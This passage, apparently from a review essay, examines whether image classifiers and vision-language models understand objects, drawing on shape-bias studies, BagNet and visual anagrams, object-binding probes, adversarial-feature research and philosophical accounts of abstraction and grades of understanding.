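| View | Does the unit mean "text"? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Information (early Dretske) | No, at most "text or rivets" | Whether anything except text activates it |
| Function, based on visible causes (Neander) | Probably not; more likely a pattern of strokes | Which visible pattern training strengthened |
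| Function, based on successful use (Millikan, Shea) | Yes, if rivets are only a side effect | Whether the response to rivets also helped to lower the loss |
| Role in reasoning | No, or only in a very limited sense | Whether the network can use it in negations, generalisations and inferences |
| Derived meaning (Searle) | Only as a label that people gave it | Whether training can create functions that don't depend on human purposes |
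| Räz | Uncertain | Whether independent methods and artificial pictures agree on "text" |
| Freiesleben | Probably not by itself, but a group of units might represent text | Whether the group is active with text and removing it ends the role of text in the prediction |

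## Whether detectors amount to understanding objects

Even if a unit means "wheel", the network that contains it may not understand what wheels or cars are. Someone who understands what a cat is can recognise one with an unusual coat, notice if its legs are in the wrong place, and tell which legs belong to which of two cats. Changes to an image that are too small to see don't affect their answer. Researchers have tested neural networks for all four abilities.

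### A cat with an elephant's skin

Many researchers used to assume that classifiers combine edges into shapes such as wheels, and shapes into objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the alternative, that classifiers mostly recognise surface textures such as fur. They used style transfer, which redraws one photograph with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks then chose one of 16 categories for each picture. Shape bias counts only the answers that match one of the two sources:

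$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People's shape bias was 95.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 for AlexNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. ResNet-50 classified an image of a cat with an elephant's skin as "Indian elephant", and none of its top three predictions was a cat.

However, convolutional networks can learn to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent. The right label was among its top five predictions for 82.6 per cent of ordinary photographs, whereas a normally trained ResNet-50 scored only 16.4 per cent by the same measure on the repainted pictures. This fits Yosinski and colleagues' claim about useful partial information, since texture predicts ImageNet's labels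 well and training therefore puts little pressure on a network to learn other features.

Later researchers have criticised the test. Shape bias is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let convolutional networks choose from all of ImageNet's classes. The networks named the shape in only 4 per cent of the mixed pictures and the texture in 21 per cent, so three quarters of their answers matched neither. When the researchers made separate, cleaner pictures of shapes and textures, the networks recognised 46 per cent of the shapes and 63 per cent of the textures. The two sets show different kinds of object, so the gap doesn't measure a preference. But these networks evidently recognise shapes much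 better than their results on the mixed pictures suggest.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. They smoothed away texture, or cut pictures into squares and shuffled them. These figures show how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

| | Texture smoothed (%) | Shuffled, 3 × 3 squares (%) | Shuffled, 6 × 6 squares (%) |
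|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| Vision transformer | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on small-scale shape, not texture. But by their own measures, this type of smoothing leaves about half of the texture in place, while the finer shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape, so a stronger filter might have made texture look more important. The table also shows that better training made ResNet-50 much less fragile, so its fragility doesn't come only from its design.

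Training with language also seems to favour shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model. On multiple-choice questions about the mixed pictures, these models had shape biases of 52.9 to 73.8 per cent. CLIP, the encoder in many of them, scored about 60 per cent. Changing only the instructions in the question could move the shape bias as low as 49 per cent or as high as 72. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may score differently.

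Image encoders trained without language can still favour texture over shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found this in standard encoders on a small version of ImageNet, and found a clear shift towards shape when language guided the training.

### Recognising objects without their arrangement

A network could recognise every part of a bicycle and still ignore how the parts fit together. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that has no choice but to ignore this. Their BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 with receptive fields of at most 33 pixels. It calculates a score for each class from every small patch, then averages the scores over all $N$ patches:

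$$z_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_k\cdot f(x_p)$$

Here $f(x_p)$ is a list of 2,048 features of patch $p$, and $w_k$ holds the weights for class $k$. Rearranging the patches leaves the average unchanged. Brendel and Bethge point out that for such a model, a picture of five loose wheels would be better evidence of a bicycle than a picture of a complete bicycle.

Even so, BagNet's five best guesses included the right label for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet pictures. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet's. BagNet recognised book jackets mainly by their text, and so confused them with T-shirts and websites. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

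BagNet can name most ImageNet pictures without using the arrangement of their parts. To test whether ordinary networks also ignore arrangement, Brendel and Bethge gave VGG-16 pictures with scrambled shapes but similar local features. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found many of these pictures hard to recognise. When they masked several areas more than about 30 pixels apart, the effect on VGG-16 was close to the sum of the effects of masking each area alone. Deeper networks combined information from distant areas more.

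Burgert and colleagues shuffled squares, which is a less clear test of arrangement because it also cuts through small parts. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 6 × 6 grid has squares of about 37 pixels, and only about 2 per cent of all possible 33-pixel patches fit entirely within one square. So nearly all the patches BagNet uses would contain a cut, even though BagNet ignores arrangement. ResNet-50's large loss of accuracy may come as much from broken parts as from their new positions.

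Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) describe a better test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures in which both pictures consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it recognises both pictures in a pair. A model that ignored arrangement would give the same answer to both, so it would never score. Guessing at random among the nine categories would succeed on about 1.2 per cent of pairs.

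| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Both pictures recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3 | 5.5 |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 84.1 | 61.1 |
| SigLIP, trained on captions | 75.0 | 77.8 |

ResNet-50 recognised both pictures in 16.7 per cent of pairs. Two models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they use arrangement. The scores rise in steps of about 1.4 percentage points, which suggests that there were only 72 pairs, so small differences mean little.

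The anagrams also show that a network can rely more on outlines than on textures (shape bias) without using how the outlines fit together. Training on repainted pictures greatly increased networks' shape bias but hardly changed their anagram scores.

To find out how DINOv2 recognises the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues restricted the attention between patches in one layer at a time. The score fell sharply when each patch in a middle layer could draw only on patches up to two steps away, but hardly changed when it could draw only on more distant patches. DINOv2's success therefore depends on combining information from across the picture. Olah and colleagues' car circuit did not show whether a network's final answer depends on how parts are arranged. In the best of these transformers it clearly does, but the evidence for ordinary convolutional classifiers is much weaker.

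### Which patches belong to the same object

If two dogs overlap in a photograph, a list of detected heads and legs doesn't show which ones belong to the same dog. Psychologists call the grouping of features into objects "binding". A vision transformer has no component designed for binding, but training might still produce a signal for it.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for such a signal with a probe that takes the activations $x$ and $y$ of two patches and estimates the probability that they show the same object:

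$$P(\text{same object})=\sigma\big(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y+b\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The probe learns the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the constant $b$, while the transformer stays fixed. Multiplying the two patches' activations together lets the probe compare them, much as an attention head does. A probe that only added up evidence from each patch did much worse.

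Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. The best probe, on a large version of DINOv2, was right 90.2 per cent of the time, making nearly two thirds fewer errors. Probes reached 84.2 per cent on a transformer trained on ImageNet labels and 82.9 per cent on CLIP, but only 76.3 per cent on a transformer trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, so the signal depends on the training task, not just the architecture.

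A probe that compared two patches directly was better at telling whether they belonged to the same object than one that first assigned each patch to a class. This suggests that the network doesn't rely on class alone, although class is enough to rule out pairs such as a patch of dog and a patch of chair. In a test picture with several red cars, DINOv2's middle layers separated the cars, while its later layers increasingly grouped them together.

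To test whether the network uses the signal, Li and colleagues shuffled it among the patches in one layer. A separate program trained to outline individual objects from the network's activations then scored 28.2 per cent instead of 35.1, and DINOv2 became worse at its original training task. This suggests that the signal is useful, but Li and colleagues assume that their probe separates it cleanly from everything else the patches represent. If it doesn't, shuffling may have disturbed other information too. They say they have not shown that binding causes better performance.

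The average accuracy also hides a weakness. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answers depend on the distance $d$ between two patches of the same object, and found that they roughly follow

$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c$$

In one test of DINOv3, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 steps apart. It levelled off at about 0.43, with a length scale $\lambda$ of 5.5 patches. CLIP showed the same pattern. The probe correctly joined 97.5 per cent of patch pairs on small objects, but only 61.6 per cent on the largest.

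Some decline is expected because neighbouring patches look alike, but the constant $c$ means that distant patches still share some signal. Singal found that this shared signal depends more on the object's class than on the individual object. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, even when distance and size were the same. Comparing the patches' overall similarity gave a gap only about half as large. These transformers therefore have a limited form of binding, which works best for nearby patches and sometimes mistakes two objects of the same class, such as two dogs, for one object.

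### Changes too small to see

Adversarial examples are the hardest evidence to reconcile with understanding. In the ski-resort example from Bau and colleagues, an attack that left the picture looking the same changed the activity of detectors that normally help the network, such as its snow detector.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, had already proposed an explanation. They argue that many attacks exploit real patterns in photographs that help to predict the label but that people don't notice. For a choice between two classes, with the label $y$ equal to 1 or −1, a feature $f$ is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted small change $\delta$:

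$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\big]>0$$

Suppose a network classifies an image by adding up one strong feature, worth 2 points for the right answer, and ten weak ones, worth 0.3 each. The total is 5, and any positive total gives the right answer. If a change too small to see lowers each feature by 0.5, the strong one falls to 1.5 and the weak ones to −0.2 each. The total is then −0.5, so the network gets the answer wrong. The weak features were useful on ordinary images but not robust to such changes.

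Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether such faint features help with ordinary pictures. They altered photographs from CIFAR-10 slightly so that a network gave each one a randomly chosen label, and trained a new network on the altered pictures with these labels. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "ship". Yet the new network correctly classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered test pictures, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent after normal training.

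The tiny alterations might have added faint traces of a recognisable ship, so a second, stricter version of the experiment gave all the images in a class the same wrong label. All dogs, for example, became "ship". A network that relied on recognisably doglike features would then mislabel ordinary dog pictures. The new network was still right 43.7 per cent of the time on ordinary pictures, so it must have learned something that predicts the true classes but that people don't notice.

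Other papers question how much this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether patterns that help one kind of training are useful in general, as natural features are. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes attacks that exploit blind spots in one network's weights instead of predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such attacks exist. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the faint features are related to familiar ones, such as small but very predictive pieces of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

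That suggestion could reconcile Ilyas and colleagues' results with those of Bau and colleagues. A snow unit may respond both to visible snow and to a faint pattern that usually comes with it. It would pass most tests for a snow detector on ordinary photographs, but an attack could stop it from responding by removing only the faint pattern. The name "snow" would then describe when the unit normally responds, but not everything it responds to.

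### Abstraction and human vision

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that layered networks perform genuine abstraction. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley replied that nobody could form such an idea. Buckner thinks convolutional networks show how a physical system could form one without inborn concepts. After many rounds of filtering and pooling, later layers respond to what different examples have in common and largely ignore differences in position or pose.

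A network can form abstractions and still keep the wrong details. Doshi and colleagues compared how similarly each of two networks represented different pictures. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, which learned from captions, two wolves made from different pieces were more alike than a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces. In every layer of ResNet-50, sharing pieces mattered more than showing the same animal. Buckner's account is therefore more convincing for EVA-CLIP than for ResNet-50, which discards some of the arrangement that a person would use and keeps much of the surface detail.

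The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his co-authors argue that deep networks recognise objects very differently from humans. They object to treating a network as a good model of human vision just because it predicts people's answers or brain activity. A good prediction doesn't show which features produced it, so they want experiments that change one property at a time, as psychologists do with people.

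The scores of the 33-pixel version of BagNet had a correlation of 0.88 with those of VGG-16 on ImageNet pictures. Brendel and Bethge took this as a first hint that the two use similar strategies. But even if people's answers correlated just as strongly with BagNet's scores, we couldn't conclude that people ignore the arrangement of parts, because an object's parts and its overall shape usually appear together in ordinary photographs.

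The controlled tests described above give Bowers and his co-authors good support for older classifiers, which still name scrambled objects and change their answers after invisible edits. The case is weaker for some newer models, because CLIP's losses in Burgert and colleagues' tests almost matched people's and the best anagram scores came close to human ones. But similar scores could come from different processes, and these results don't show that the newer models resist adversarial changes.

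Buckner and Bowers can both be right, because a network can form genuine abstractions that differ from ours. If understanding a cat means being able to identify cats in some general way, Buckner's argument strongly supports the view that networks understand cats. But if it means picking out the same properties people do, and so judging strange cats sensibly too, the evidence from unusual pictures matters more than accuracy on ordinary ones.

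### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three grades of it rather than giving a single yes-or-no answer. Conceptual understanding means connecting the different appearances or descriptions of one thing. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into particular facts and keeping track of changes. Principled understanding means replacing many memorised facts with a compact rule that explains them.

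Their main example of the conceptual grade is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages, and activates most strongly only for that bridge. When researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

Image classifiers partly meet this standard. Face units respond to faces of different sizes and poses, and removing some detectors makes the classifier worse at recognizing particular classes. But most single units are much less specific, as the Monarch butterfly unit showed, so groups of units or directions are more likely to meet the standard. CLIP comes closest because some of its units respond to photographs, drawings and the written name of the same thing, although it often confuses a written word with the thing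 it names.

The second grade fits image classifiers less well. A scene classifier can learn that aeroplanes often occur with hangars, but that is a general regularity, not a fact about a particular aeroplane. An ordinary classifier also processes each photograph separately and keeps no record of it, so it can't follow an object as it moves or changes. The binding signal in vision transformers comes slightly closer, since it concerns which patches belong together in a particular picture.

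Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the principled grade of understanding with networks that stop relying on memorised examples during training and switch to a simpler solution that works on new cases. A car circuit that requires windows above wheels is also a compact rule that covers many cars. But the rule is for recognising cars, and it doesn't connect the position of the wheels with their function of carrying the car. A wheel detector is even weaker evidence of principled understanding.

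Beckmann and Queloz also argue that sophisticated mechanisms and crude shortcuts coexist in one model, so the useful question is which of them handles a given task. The same image classifier might recognise cars partly from the arrangement of their parts, but tench from the fingers of the anglers holding them. An overall verdict on whether it understands objects would hide this difference.

### Models that can answer questions about objects

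The multimodal models of 2026 can do things that a pure classifier can't, such as explain what a wheel is for. That makes the two higher grades more plausible for them, but a correct explanation may come from the language model's knowledge and be little evidence of how the image encoder recognises wheels. Claims about their vision need tests in which the answer depends on the picture.

In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on openly available models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. In one test, they printed the name of one object across a picture of another and asked which of 16 options best described the image. People chose the pictured object in 67.5 per cent of the answers that matched either the object or the word. The figure was 93.4 per cent for Gemma-4-12B, 56.7 per cent for InternVL3.5-8B,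 and from 29.4 to 96.5 per cent within the Qwen3.5 family.

These differences reflect preferences more than abilities. When instructed to pick the written word, Gemma-4-12B did so 98.7 per cent of the time, and when instructed to pick the object, 99.0 per cent. It can therefore tell a word from an object and report either. CLIP did this much less well when Lemesle and colleagues gave it more precise captions.

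Instructions helped much less with pictures that blended the coarse forms of one object with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse object in 79.5 per cent of cases, compared with 44.1 per cent for Gemma-4-12B. Asking for the coarse object raised the model's figure only to 56.5 per cent. Probes showed that several of the properties that instructions failed to bring out were hard to read from the information the image encoder passed to the language model, which may explain why the instructions failed.

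*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that leading models at the time recognised the shapes of familiar objects much better than abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect at both. The models apparently relied on identifying the object and had a less general grasp of shape than people do. Newer models may have improved.

Gavrikov and colleagues found that adding a few learned inputs to the image encoder, while keeping all of its weights fixed, can also change what a model reports. When coarse detail conflicted with fine detail, or foreground with background, models with these inputs chose the requested object in 87 to 99 per cent of cases. Instructions had reached at most 68 per cent on the same models and conflicts. The encoders could evidently extract the information needed, but their normal output didn't contain it in a form that the language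 model could use.
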